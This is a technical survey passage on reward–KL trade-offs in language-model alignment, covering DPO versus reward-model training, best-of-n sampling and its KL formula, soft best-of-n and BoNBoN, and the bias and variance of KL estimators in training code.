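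*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tilted optimum favours the worse of two responses if the reference model favours it strongly enough. This happens in the ternary table at β = 2, where the optimum gives the third token a probability of 0.472 and the first 0.327, although people prefer the first. The first token becomes the more likely of the two when β falls below about 1.2.

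They conclude that DPO and the two-stage method optimize different objectives whenever the optimum prefers the worse token, but this doesn't follow with unlimited data. At β = 2, DPO's loss still has its minimum at the tilted optimum, and Shi and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if both model classes are large enough. The objectives do differ when each pair appears in the data with only one winner, because DPO then keeps widening the margin. So the ternary source suggests that the number of comparisons per pair matters here, rather than which token the optimum prefers.

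Shi and colleagues find another effect of finite data, using responses of two tokens. The part of the reward that depends on the first token involves only k of its d features, so a reward model has to find only those k numbers. A DPO policy has to account for what the reference model will write next when it chooses the first token, and this can make all d features matter. They prove that DPO's squared error in estimating reward differences from n comparisons is at least of order d/n, whereas a reward model trained with a standard sparsity penalty achieves about √(k·log d/n).

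The second expression is smaller only when n is below roughly d²/(k·log d), so the two bounds show an advantage for moderate amounts of data. An estimator that uses more computation to search for the best k features achieves about k·log d/n, which is better at any n if k is small. The proof also fixes the second token's parameters at their true values for both methods.

### Sampling noise and early stopping

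Even with the right model class and unlimited data, an algorithm that estimates its updates from samples may fail to reach the optimum. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, using a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They couldn't list all its possible responses, but they chose tasks with an explicit formula for the target distribution. In one task, every text had to contain the word "amazing", which appears in about one in 10,000 of the original model's texts. The target is the original model's distribution restricted to texts with that word.

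Some points on the optimal curve are easy to compute for a target of this kind. Always including the word requires a KL divergence of at least −log(0.0001) = 9.21 nats, and including it half the time requires at least 3.91 nats.

Their main algorithm samples texts, weights each by the ratio of its target probability to its probability under the sampling policy, and trains the policy towards the weighted samples. Subtracting a baseline from the weights leaves the average update unchanged and reduces its variance, so any difference in results comes from noise. With batches of 256 texts, the version with a baseline reached a 50% success rate after 1 million samples, while the version without one never did. Larger batches also reduce noise but use up samples faster. With batches of 2,048, the baseline version needed 4 million samples to reach the same rate.

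Across six tasks of this type, Korbak and colleagues also compared their method with reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning without the penalty satisfied the constraints quickly but moved far from the original model and lost diversity. The penalty limited the drift, though diversity still fell and training was unstable. They measured every method's distance to the same target, which puts the penalized method at a disadvantage because its optimum differs from that target. At β = 0.1, for instance, a perfectly trained penalized policy would use the word "amazing" 69% of the time, and the target's KL divergence from it would be 0.37 nats. Part of the penalized method's measured distance may therefore come from its objective rather than from poor optimization.

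Early stopping can leave a policy short of the optimum for its chosen β without making it inefficient. Suppose that each update takes the reward minus β times the log ratio for every response, adds a multiple of this to the response's log probability, and then renormalizes. A policy that starts at the reference model then remains a tilted optimum throughout training, with an effective β that falls towards the chosen one. On the ternary source with β = 1, one step with a multiplier of 0.5 lands exactly on the table's β = 2 row. That policy is 0.056 nats from the optimum for β = 1, but it has no reward gap. Ordinary gradient steps on the same three probabilities leave the frontier slightly. One large step to 0.179 nats ends 0.002 below it.

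### Bounds on log Z

For small models, the distance to the tilted optimum can be estimated even when the responses can't all be listed. By the shortfall equation, this distance is log Z minus 1/β times the policy's objective, and only log Z is hard to estimate. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) bound log Z from above and below in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*.

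The basic tool is an importance weight, which is π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) divided by the probability that a proposal distribution gives the response y. If responses come from the proposal, the average weight is Z, and the average log weight is log Z minus the proposal's KL divergence from the tilted optimum. If they come from the tilted optimum instead, the average log weight is log Z plus the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The two average log weights therefore bracket log Z, and the gap between them is the sum of the two divergences.

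On the ternary source at β = 1, with the reference model as the proposal, the bounds on log Z are 0.705 and 1.137, and its true value is 0.916. Averaging two weights before taking the logarithm tightens the bounds to 0.794 and 1.038. For the upper bound, one of the two draws comes from the tilted optimum. The tighter bounds imply that the reference model's distance to the optimum is between 0.089 and 0.333 nats. The exact value is 0.211.

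Long responses need a better method, because nearly all complete samples may have negligible weight. Sequential Monte Carlo builds many responses in parallel, one token at a time. At each step it copies promising partial responses and drops poor ones, using a learned function called the "twist" to score each one by how good its completions are likely to be. An inaccurate twist widens the bracket but doesn't invalidate it, because the estimate of Z is still correct on average.

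Zhao and colleagues use the bounds to estimate the KL divergence in both directions, which can reveal whether a method such as PPO has dropped some kinds of good response. The three-action bandit shows why both directions are needed. The policy that dropped one good action has a divergence of only 0.693 nats from the tilted optimum, but the optimum's divergence from that policy is about 9.3 nats.

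The upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the tilted optimum. One way to get such a sample is to draw responses from the reference model and accept each with probability proportional to exp(r/β). For the "amazing" task, this would take about 10,000 draws per accepted text.

### What small problems leave out

Enumerating every response quickly becomes impossible as the vocabulary and response length grow. A vocabulary of three tokens gives 59,049 responses of ten tokens, but a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion responses of just two tokens. The problems that can still be solved exactly are short or have a special structure that real text lacks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results rest on "strong assumptions" about how the model generates text. In their set-up, no token can change the value of another. They believe the results extend further but leave this to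 future work.

Bandit problems also leave out generalization. An algorithm can change one response in a table of three probabilities without affecting the others, whereas an update to a network changes its behaviour on many prompts at once. Shi and colleagues represent a little of this with their restricted classes, but they choose the restrictions to make one method fail, so their examples prove that such failures are possible without showing that they are common.

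They tested their predictions on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model with a public safety dataset. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The results matched the theory when only one of the two was weak. When both were weak, a gap appeared, which they attributed to the reward model being too weak. When neither was weakened, both methods should have the same optimum in theory, but optimizing the reward directly beat online DPO, and by a wider margin as they scaled the reward up from 0.4 to 4. They expected from their analysis that online DPO would have trouble at large reward scales, because its objective then drifts away from the true one during training. They list the small size of their models as a limitation.

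## Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

Researchers can't compute the exact optimal curve for real language models, so they usually compare a trained policy with best-of-n. Best-of-n involves no training run, so a poor result can't come from a badly tuned optimizer. When people's preferences change, a developer only has to update the reward model, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out. Best-of-n also has a single setting, n, which a simple formula converts into a KL divergence, whereas researchers have to estimate a trained policy's KL from samples.

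### The KL formula

Suppose that no two responses have the same reward and that each response is very unlikely, so the distribution of rewards is practically continuous. Let a response's rank u be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score below it. When responses are drawn from the reference model, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Its rank therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, while the reference density is 1. Best-of-n leaves the choice among responses of equal rank unchanged, so the log ratio of a response at rank u is

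log n + (n − 1)·log u.

Under best-of-n, log u averages −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula depends only on n, not on the prompt, the reward model or the language model. It gives 0.193 nats for n = 2, 0.636 for n = 4, 1.835 for n = 16 and 5.909 for n = 1,000. Each further doubling of n adds at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, so best-of-n covers only the low-divergence end of many plots. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws.

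### Discrete responses and ties

Many papers treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2025) proves that it is only an upper bound when the set of responses is finite. Its simplest case is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-10 returns the better output almost every time, at a KL of 0.685 nats. The KL in this case can never exceed log 2, about 0.693 nats, but the formula gives 1.403 at n = 10 and keeps growing with n.

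In the proof, the excess comes from treating each response as a range of distinct ranks. A response with reference probability 0.5, for example, covers half of the ranks between 0 and 1. The continuous formula counts the extra weight on the top of that range as divergence, but both ends are the same response, so best-of-n sampling can't make one more likely than the other. The total excess is the sum of this spurious divergence over all responses.

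Beirami and colleagues also show that the excess is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws from the reference model give the same response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula is at most 0.02 nats too high at n = 100. But the excess grows without limit once n is much larger than 1/ε, where ε is the reference model's probability of generating the best response.

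These results assume that every response has its own reward, which Beirami and colleagues call a fairly unrestrictive assumption. That seems right for a learned reward model with a real-valued score, but it is wrong for a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, because millions of different responses then tie. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it can't favour one correct answer over another. Its effect therefore depends on the total probability of each reward level, however rare the individual responses are.

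In the earlier example, the reference model succeeds 10% of the time. Best-of-n fails only if all n draws fail, so its success rate is s = 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Like tilting, it preserves the reference model's proportions within the correct answers and within the incorrect ones. Every best-of-n policy is therefore a tilted optimum and lies exactly on the optimal curve. The earlier formula for a tilted optimum with success rate s gives its true KL.

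| n | Success rate | True KL | KL from the formula | Best success rate at the formula's KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.037 | 0.193 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.217 | 0.636 | 0.554 |
| 16 | 0.815 | 1.416 | 1.835 | 0.917 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 2.291 | 3.174 | 1.000 |

A researcher who used the formula would plot best-of-4 at 0.636 nats. The optimum succeeds about 55% of the time at that divergence, so the researcher would conclude that best-of-4 loses 21 percentage points, when it actually loses none.

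With several prompts, best-of-n has a small but real loss relative to the optimum, because it uses the same n for every prompt while the optimum uses the same β. In the earlier example with one hard and one easy prompt, best-of-4 averages a reward of 0.672 at 0.161 nats, and the optimum reaches 0.678 at the same divergence.

The formula can overstate KL but never understate it, so published curves that rely on it may make best-of-n look less efficient than it is, as Beirami and colleagues note. They list the studies by Stiennon, Gao and their colleagues among those that used it. Those studies found best-of-n more efficient than reinforcement learning, and correcting the KL could only widen that gap. But when a trained policy appears to beat best-of-n, the reason may be that the formula overstates best-of-n's KL.

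### A tighter bound and an estimator

Beirami and colleagues tighten the bound by treating the best response exactly and everything else as continuous. If the best response has reference probability ε, best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the KL is at most

d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ·[log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]·log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε).

For the model with two equally likely outputs, this gives 0.687 nats at n = 10, close to the true 0.685.

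In practice, nobody knows which response is best or how likely it is. The proposed estimator therefore evaluates d_n at the reference probability of the response that best-of-n returned, and averages the result over many runs. It never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true KL. They have not proved this, but they found no counterexample in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

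The estimator can be noisy. One of their constructed cases has 200 possible responses, of which the best three have probabilities of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. As n grows, the true KL rises in steps, levelling off until n is large enough that the next rare response is likely to be sampled. Near a step, the estimate depends heavily on whether the samples include that response.

They also tried four prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset on Gemma 9B IT, Google's instruction-tuned model, including requests for three tips on staying healthy and for the function of a computer motherboard. As rewards, they used the response's log probability under the model and, in a second run, its negative length. For prompts that leave little room for variation, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20, while the estimator stayed close to the tighter bound. They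 describe the four prompts as cherry-picked, so the results show that the problem occurs in a real model but not how common it is.

The correction helps less with ties. In the example with a 10% success rate, the tighter bound for best-of-4 is 0.635 nats even if ε is the probability of all correct answers together. Most of the excess comes from the 90% of responses that are incorrect, which the bound still treats as continuous. The estimator does better if it uses the total probability of all responses with the same reward as the returned one, averaging 0.287 nats against a true value of 0.217. If it uses the probability of the individual response, and every response is rare, it gives almost the uncorrected value of 0.636. When the reward is 0 or 1, it is simpler to estimate the success rate on each prompt and calculate the KL directly.

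### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

The KL formula is exact when rewards are continuous. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives the reward that best-of-n obtains for that KL in terms of win rate, the probability that a policy's response beats a fresh response from the reference model. Using the win rate is the same as taking the rank u as the reward. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), because its n draws and the fresh response are all equally likely to be the best of the n + 1.

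The optimum for this reward weights each response by e^(cu), where c is 1/β. At 0.636 nats, c is 4.92 and the optimum's win rate is 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for best-of-4. By the gap identity, best-of-4 is 0.02 nats from the optimum. The difference in win rate is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum wins 67.6%. At n = 16 the difference is about 0.01 percentage points.

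The two policies are close because best-of-n weights a response by uⁿ⁻¹, which equals e^((n − 1)·log u). Near the top rank, log u is almost equal to u − 1, so the two policies' weights have nearly the same shape where most of the probability lies.

The theorem assumes continuous rewards. Gui and colleagues justify this by arguing that a language model has so many possible responses, each so unlikely, that the true KL is almost equal to its upper bound. This is probably true of long open-ended answers, but not of short factual ones, such as naming the capital of France. Ties also lower the win rate. With a 10% base success rate and ties counted as half a win, best-of-4 has a win rate of 62.2%, compared with 80% if there were no ties.

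Near-optimality in win rate also doesn't guarantee near-optimality in reward. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Stretching the scale at the top leaves its choices unchanged, but it changes which policy is optimal. The table gives the share of the largest possible reward gain that best-of-n achieves at its own KL, for three distributions of the reference model's rewards:

| Reward distribution | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
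|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (rank) | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Normal | 91.2% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Exponential, with a long upper tail | 68.3% | 72.3% | 76.3% |

When a few rare responses are much better than the rest, the optimum concentrates on them, while best-of-n also uses KL on responses that are only slightly above average. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns the middle response half of the time and earns 0.239 at 0.425 nats. The optimum with the same KL returns the middle response 19% of the time and earns 0.318. Best-of-n gets close to the optimal curve only when n is about 50.

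Gui and colleagues prefer the win rate because, they say, preference data determine the reward only up to an order-preserving transformation. That is true if people always choose the better response. Under the usual preference model, choices are noisy and their frequencies also determine the differences between scores, so the reward's scale carries information. A plot of reward-model scores against KL divergence therefore needs separate evidence that best-of-n is near the frontier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n was close to their estimate of the optimum on two tasks, for n up to 10,000.

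At least when rewards are normally distributed, best-of-n behaves somewhat like a tilted optimum whose β falls slowly as n grows. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximation, under what it calls strong assumptions, in which β is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards and falls roughly as 1/√(2·log n). Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 lowers β only from about 0.42 standard deviations to 0.27.

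### Long responses

Yang and colleagues show that best-of-n is near-optimal in expected reward itself, but only in the limit of long responses. They model a response as m independent tokens with additive rewards, allow the optimal policy a KL divergence of δ nats per token from the reference model, and set n = e^(mδ). As m grows, the difference in reward per token between best-of-n and the optimal policy goes to zero, as does the KL divergence between them divided by m.

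By the theory of rare events, the probability that the reference model writes a response with the token frequencies of the tilted optimum is roughly e^(−mδ). With e^(mδ) draws, one such response is likely to appear, and any response with a much higher reward is likely to be too rare to appear.

Only the divergence per token vanishes in this theorem, so the divergence for the whole response could still grow, though more slowly than the response's length. The number of draws is also unrealistic. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token response needs e²⁰ (about 485 million) draws.

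But with a fixed n, the normal row of the table applies, because the sum of many independent token rewards is close to normal. Best-of-4 then gets about 91% of the possible gain, however long the response is.

### Smoothed best-of-n

Best-of-n always chooses the top response, so it gives only one point on the plot for each n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* adds a temperature that serves as β. The method still draws n responses, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). It approaches ordinary best-of-n as β goes to zero and the reference model as β becomes very large. If n grows while β stays fixed, the policy approaches the tilted optimum for that β.

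For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the optimum's KL divergence from the smoothed policy is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. At β = 0.5 and n = 100, this bound is just under 0.014 nats. At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 nats takes about 550,000 draws. Smoothing therefore works best at larger β, on the left of the plot. In the three-response example, it came close to the optimal curve where ordinary best-of-n did not, as long as β wasn't too small for the number of draws.

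The paper also claims that the 1/n rate can't be improved, which appears to be a mistake. Suppose two equally likely responses have rewards 0 and 1, and e^(1/β) = 3. The optimum picks the better response 75% of the time, and smoothed best-of-2 picks it 62.5% of the time. The divergence between them is 0.035 nats, but the paper's expression for this case gives 0.125. As n grows, the error in the probabilities shrinks as 1/n and the divergence as 1/n². The upper bound remains valid, so the method needs fewer draws than the bound implies.

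Smoothing also limits how far the policy can move. Aminian and colleagues bound its KL from the reference model by

log(n/[1 + (n − 1)·exp(−R_max/β)]),

where rewards lie between 0 and R_max. However large n is, this never exceeds R_max/β, which is 2 nats for β = 0.5 and R_max = 1. A limit of this kind is useful when the reward model is unreliable. In their experiment with a language model of 1 billion parameters, a large n made responses worse under a weak reward model, according to another model acting as judge, and smoothing reduced the damage.

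### The inference cost

A reward–KL plot doesn't show how much computation each method uses. A trained policy generates one response per question, whereas best-of-16 generates and scores sixteen. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison not fully fair. If training a policy takes as much computation as generating 15 million responses, best-of-16 uses that much extra computation after a million questions, because it generates 15 more responses for each one. Scoring the responses adds to this total.

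Accounting for computation can also reverse the ranking of two methods that involve no training. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a method they call rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one reaches a set reward. If a fraction w of the reference model's responses reach that reward, the method needs 1/w draws on average, its KL is −log w, and its win rate is 1 − w/2. At w = 0.4 its win rate is 80%, the same as that of best-of-4, but it uses an average of 2.5 draws instead of four. Its KL is 0.916 nats instead of 0.636, so best-of-4 looks better on the reward–KL plot. They leave open how to optimise reward, KL and computation together.

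Another way to save draws is to choose among n candidates for each block of tokens instead of for the whole response. Beirami and colleagues report that this blockwise method generally reaches similar trade-offs with an n one-tenth as large. It needs a reward model that can score unfinished responses. The KL accumulates over the blocks, so its upper bound is the expected number of blocks times (log n − (n − 1)/n).

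### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A developer can do the extra computation of best-of-n once, during training, by teaching a model to produce the same distribution in a single draw. A model that matched this distribution exactly would have the same reward and KL as best-of-n. Where best-of-n is close to the optimal curve, imitating it can therefore move a trained policy towards that curve.

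The obvious way to train a model to match best-of-n sampling is to fine-tune the reference model on best-of-n outputs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best-of-n policy minimizes the fine-tuning loss. But Gui and colleagues found that this method used data inefficiently and improved only marginally on the reference model. It also discards the n − 1 losing responses.

Their alternative uses the best and the worst of each n draws. Under an exact best-of-n policy, the log ratio of the best response exceeds that of the worst by an average of

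(n − 1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 18.15 nats for n = 8. A squared loss pushes the difference for each pair towards this number, so the developer has no β to tune. Their full method, BoNBoN, combines this loss with fine-tuning on the best responses.

Best-of-n doesn't exactly minimize the squared loss, because the difference varies from pair to pair under best-of-n. For n = 2, an unconstrained policy minimizes the loss by weighting rank u by e^(2u). This tilted policy has the highest win rate possible at its KL divergence, 65.7% at 0.152 nats, and is slightly closer to the reference model than best-of-2 is.

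Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, with n = 8. It achieved a much higher win rate than the other training methods at a similar change in average response length. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about the reward–KL trade-off, because the comparison uses length instead of KL. Researchers also have to estimate an imitating model's KL from samples, whereas they can calculate best-of-n's KL from n.

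## Estimating a trained model's KL from samples

Researchers estimate a trained policy's horizontal position on a reward–KL plot by drawing responses from the policy and computing each one's probability under both the policy and the reference model. Because the responses come from the policy, even a small sample can yield an estimate of 50 nats. When an optimum is estimated from the reference model's samples instead, the number of samples limits how large the estimated divergence can be.

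### Three estimators

Let ℓ be the log ratio of a sampled response, and let w = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), which equals e^(−ℓ). Three common estimators average one of these quantities over the sample:

- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ℓ²/2
- k3 = ℓ + w − 1

The mean of k1 is the KL by definition, so k1 is unbiased. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes k2 as a good estimator despite its bias, then derives k3, which is unbiased and still has low variance. k3 adds w − 1 to k1, which doesn't change the average because the mean of w under the policy is 1. The added term makes every value non-negative, because log w is never greater than w − 1, and it tends to reduce the variance, since w is high when ℓ is low.

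The table gives each estimator's mean and standard deviation for a single sampled response, in three problems that each have two possible responses. The first column shows how training changed the probability of the response it made less likely.

| Change in probability | True KL | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 ± 0.199 | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 0.020 ± 0.005 |
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.368 ± 0.659 | 0.285 ± 0.337 | 0.368 ± 0.674 |
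| 0.3 to 0.001 | 0.350 | 0.350 ± 0.192 | 0.079 ± 0.512 | 0.350 ± 9.27 |

In the top row, getting the standard error down to a tenth of the KL takes about 9,700 responses with k1 and eight with k3. The k1 estimate can also be negative, which happens in 32% of samples of five responses. The log ratio is 0.182 for the response that became more likely and −0.223 for the other, so a sample with two of the first and three of the second gives a k1 estimate of −0.061, while k3 gives 0.022.

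In the bottom row, the ranking reverses. The response that training almost eliminated has w = 300 and a k3 value of 293, while the other response has a k3 value of 0.056. About 84% of k3's mean comes from the rare response, which appears once in 1,000 draws. A sample of 100 draws doesn't include it 90% of the time, and the k3 estimate is then 0.056, a sixth of the true KL. If the rare response appears once, the k3 estimate is 2.99. The k1 estimate is 0.356 without the rare response and 0.295 with it.

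k3 adds w − 1 exactly once, but this isn't always the best multiple. The multiple that minimizes the variance is the Jeffreys divergence divided by the variance of w. It is 0.97 in the top row and 0.02 in the bottom one, where k3 adds about fifty times too much of the correction.

k2 can be biased in either direction. It is too low in the table, but if whole-response log ratios follow a normal distribution, as they do for a tilted optimum with normal rewards, k2 averages KL + KL²/2, which is 60 when the true KL is 10 nats. Training code usually avoids this by applying the formulas to each token and summing the results. If those 10 nats came from 200 independent tokens with normal log ratios, the token version of k2 would average 10.25. k3 also behaves better on tokens, because the ratios of many tokens no longer multiply together.

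*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) compared k1, k2 and k3 on random problems with 100 possible responses. k2 had a smaller error than k1 in small samples but a larger error in large samples, where its bias remained. k3 was generally more accurate than k1. The policies tested were moderately close to the reference, so the results don't apply to a policy that has nearly eliminated responses that are common under the reference.

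### Exact KL at every token

A sampled token is only one of the tokens that the policy could have written at that position, and the model has already computed the probabilities of all the others. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use this information. At each position t of a sampled response, they compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, given the tokens so far, and add up the results:

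Σ_t Σ_v π(v|x, y_<t) · log[π(v|x, y_<t)/π_ref(v|x, y_<t)],

where v runs over the vocabulary and the end-of-response marker. They call it a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, after a statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given something already known.

The estimator is unbiased because, for a fixed prefix, this next-token KL is the mean of the sampled token's log ratio, so replacing the log ratio with it at every position leaves the overall average unchanged. The estimate can't be negative because it is a sum of KL divergences.

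Suppose both models start a response with A or B, each with probability 0.5. The reference model then assigns probability 0.5 to each of two possible second tokens. The policy assigns them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 after A, and 0.9 and 0.1 after B. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator gives 0.020 for every response that starts with A and 0.368 for every response that starts with B. Its standard deviation is 0.174, compared with 0.517 for k1. The remaining noise comes entirely from whether the sampled response starts with A or B.

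The estimator adds only a few operations per vocabulary word, which is little compared with the arithmetic already needed to generate a token. Generation requires a score for every word in the vocabulary, and each score takes as many multiplications as the model's internal representation has dimensions. Memory can be a bigger problem, as *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes. For a 200-token response and a vocabulary of 50,000, the code handles 10 million probabilities per model instead of 200, although it can process them in pieces.

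The Rao-Blackwellized estimator can have higher variance than k1, contrary to a proof that Amini and colleagues also present. Suppose the policy starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, while the reference model starts with each half of the time. Both models stop after A. After B, the policy always writes C and stops, which the reference model does with probability 1/9. Both of the policy's responses have a log ratio of 0.588, so k1 gives the exact KL from a single response. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator gives 0.368 for A and 2.565 for BC, which is correct on average but has a standard deviation of 0.659.

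The low log ratio at B and the high one at C cancel in k1, but averaging each position separately removes the cancellation. This can also happen whenever a policy is close to the reference model restricted to acceptable responses, such as the target in the "amazing" task of Korbak and colleagues, because the policy's log ratio is then nearly the same for every response.

### The test on film reviews

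On a real model, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator had the lowest variance. Amini and colleagues used a GPT-2 model trained on IMDb film reviews as the reference and fine-tuned it with DPO to write positive reviews. They took 512 prompts, each the first few tokens of a review, and drew 4,000 responses to each from the fine-tuned model. The table shows the mean estimate and its standard deviation for different numbers of responses per prompt.

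| Estimator | 1 response | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k3 with the best multiple | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The standard deviations seem to describe an average over all 512 prompts. If so, the log ratio of a single response has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats (0.16 × √512). Reducing the standard deviation of the average from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, so the new estimator needs about half as many responses for the same precision. The benefit for placing a point on the plot is modest, because k1 already has a standard error of about 2% of the KL with one response to each of 512 prompts.

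Surprisingly, k3 averages 0.48 nats too low, although it is unbiased in theory. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability in calculating w, and the large variance to occasional negative reviews, which the original model writes often and the fine-tuned model almost never writes.

Those rare reviews could also explain the low average without any rounding error. On the same responses, k3 differs from k1 by the sample average of w minus 1, so a result of 6.28 means w averaged 0.52 instead of 1. If log ratios were normal with a KL of 6.76, half of the mean of w would come from responses that appear about once in 8,500 draws, and most sets of 4,000 would contain none of them. An unbiased estimator can therefore be too low in nearly every experiment, because a rare, very large overestimate offsets the many low results.

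The test applied k3 to whole responses, which is its worst case. The result is a good reason not to use whole-response k3 for a plot, but it doesn't show that the per-token version used in training code is equally unreliable.

### Errors that move a point

Several errors have the same source: the responses come from a distribution μ that differs from the policy π whose probabilities go into the log ratio. The average of k1 is then

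KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π).

It understates the distance between the reference model and whatever wrote the responses.

Sampling settings often cause this. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of p. For example, the policy that is polite with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the reference model, is polite 98.8% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Averaging the unadjusted log ratios over these responses gives 0.561 nats. The unadjusted policy's KL is 0.368, and the KL of the distribution that generated the responses is 0.627. If the reward is also measured on these responses, the KL should be 0.627, and a point plotted at 0.561 is too far to the left.

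If responses are sampled with top-p at p = 0.9 but the policy's probabilities are computed without it, the KL estimate is too low by at most −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, per token. Over 200 tokens, the error could reach 21 nats. Computing the policy's probabilities with the same temperature and top-p settings that produced the responses removes this error. Applying top-p to the reference model as well can make the KL infinite, because the policy may generate a token that the reference model's cut-off excludes.

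KL values logged during training often come from an older policy's samples, because the policy changes while the code is still using a batch of responses. Suppose the reference model chooses the polite response 50% of the time, an older policy chose it 60% of the time, and the current policy chooses it 70% of the time. The current policy's KL from the reference is 0.082, but averaging its log ratios over the old responses gives −0.002. Amini and colleagues found a different error in the PPO code of widely used libraries. That code reweights the old responses correctly but uses the old policy's log ratio, so its estimate is too low by KL(π‖π_old) on average, giving 0.061 in this example. PPO's clipping keeps the error small within one update, but the error can be larger when generation lags many updates behind training. For a plot, the simplest remedy is to draw new responses from the saved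 checkpoint.

Software can create the same mismatch. Many training systems generate responses with a fast inference program and compute gradients with another. Because they round differently, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities under the same model. If the training program supplies the probabilities for both the policy and the reference, the estimate is slightly too low, as the formula above shows. If the inference program supplies the policy's probabilities and the training program supplies the reference's, the discrepancy is counted as KL, and even an untrained policy appears to have positive KL. A discrepancy of 0.001 nats per token would add 1 nat over a 1,000-token response. Measuring the reference model against itself reveals this error, because the result should be zero.

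A k1 average far below zero, relative to its standard error, is a useful sign of a mismatch. k3 can't give this sign because it is never negative. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* cautions that on tokens from another source, k3 stays non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

Other errors come from how the code treats the log ratios:

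- **Cut-off length.** If measurement stops after 500 tokens but the policy writes longer responses, the estimate leaves out the KL of the later tokens. This moves the point to the left, because each further position adds a non-negative amount on average. If users also receive only 500 tokens, nothing is missing.
- **Per-token averages.** Reporting these as totals moves every point to the left and can change their order. A policy with 20 nats over 200 tokens has 0.10 per token, while one with 24 nats over 400 tokens has 0.06.
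- **Clamping at zero.** *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation* reports that AlpacaFarm, a public training codebase, replaces negative k1 values by zero. This reduces the variance but moves points to the right. In the top row of the first table, the clamped average is 0.109 nats instead of 0.020.
- **Clipping on both sides.** Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse limits of −τ and τ on the log ratio. A tighter limit reduces sampling noise, but the resulting bias remains however many responses there are. With a limit of 5 nats, no policy can appear beyond 5 nats on the plot.

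### Measuring KL and training on it

An estimator can measure KL correctly and still train the policy incorrectly. Training needs the gradient of the KL, which describes how the KL changes as the model's parameters change. Such a change affects both the value of the estimator on each response and the probability of drawing that response. For an unbiased estimator k, the gradient therefore has two parts:

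∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k·∇log π].

Code that adds k to the loss and uses automatic differentiation computes only the first part, while code that subtracts k from the reward as a fixed number computes only the second.

For k1, the first part averages to zero because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference model on average. k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but putting it in the loss gives the correct gradient on average, because its derivative is ℓ·∇log π, whose mean is the gradient of the KL.

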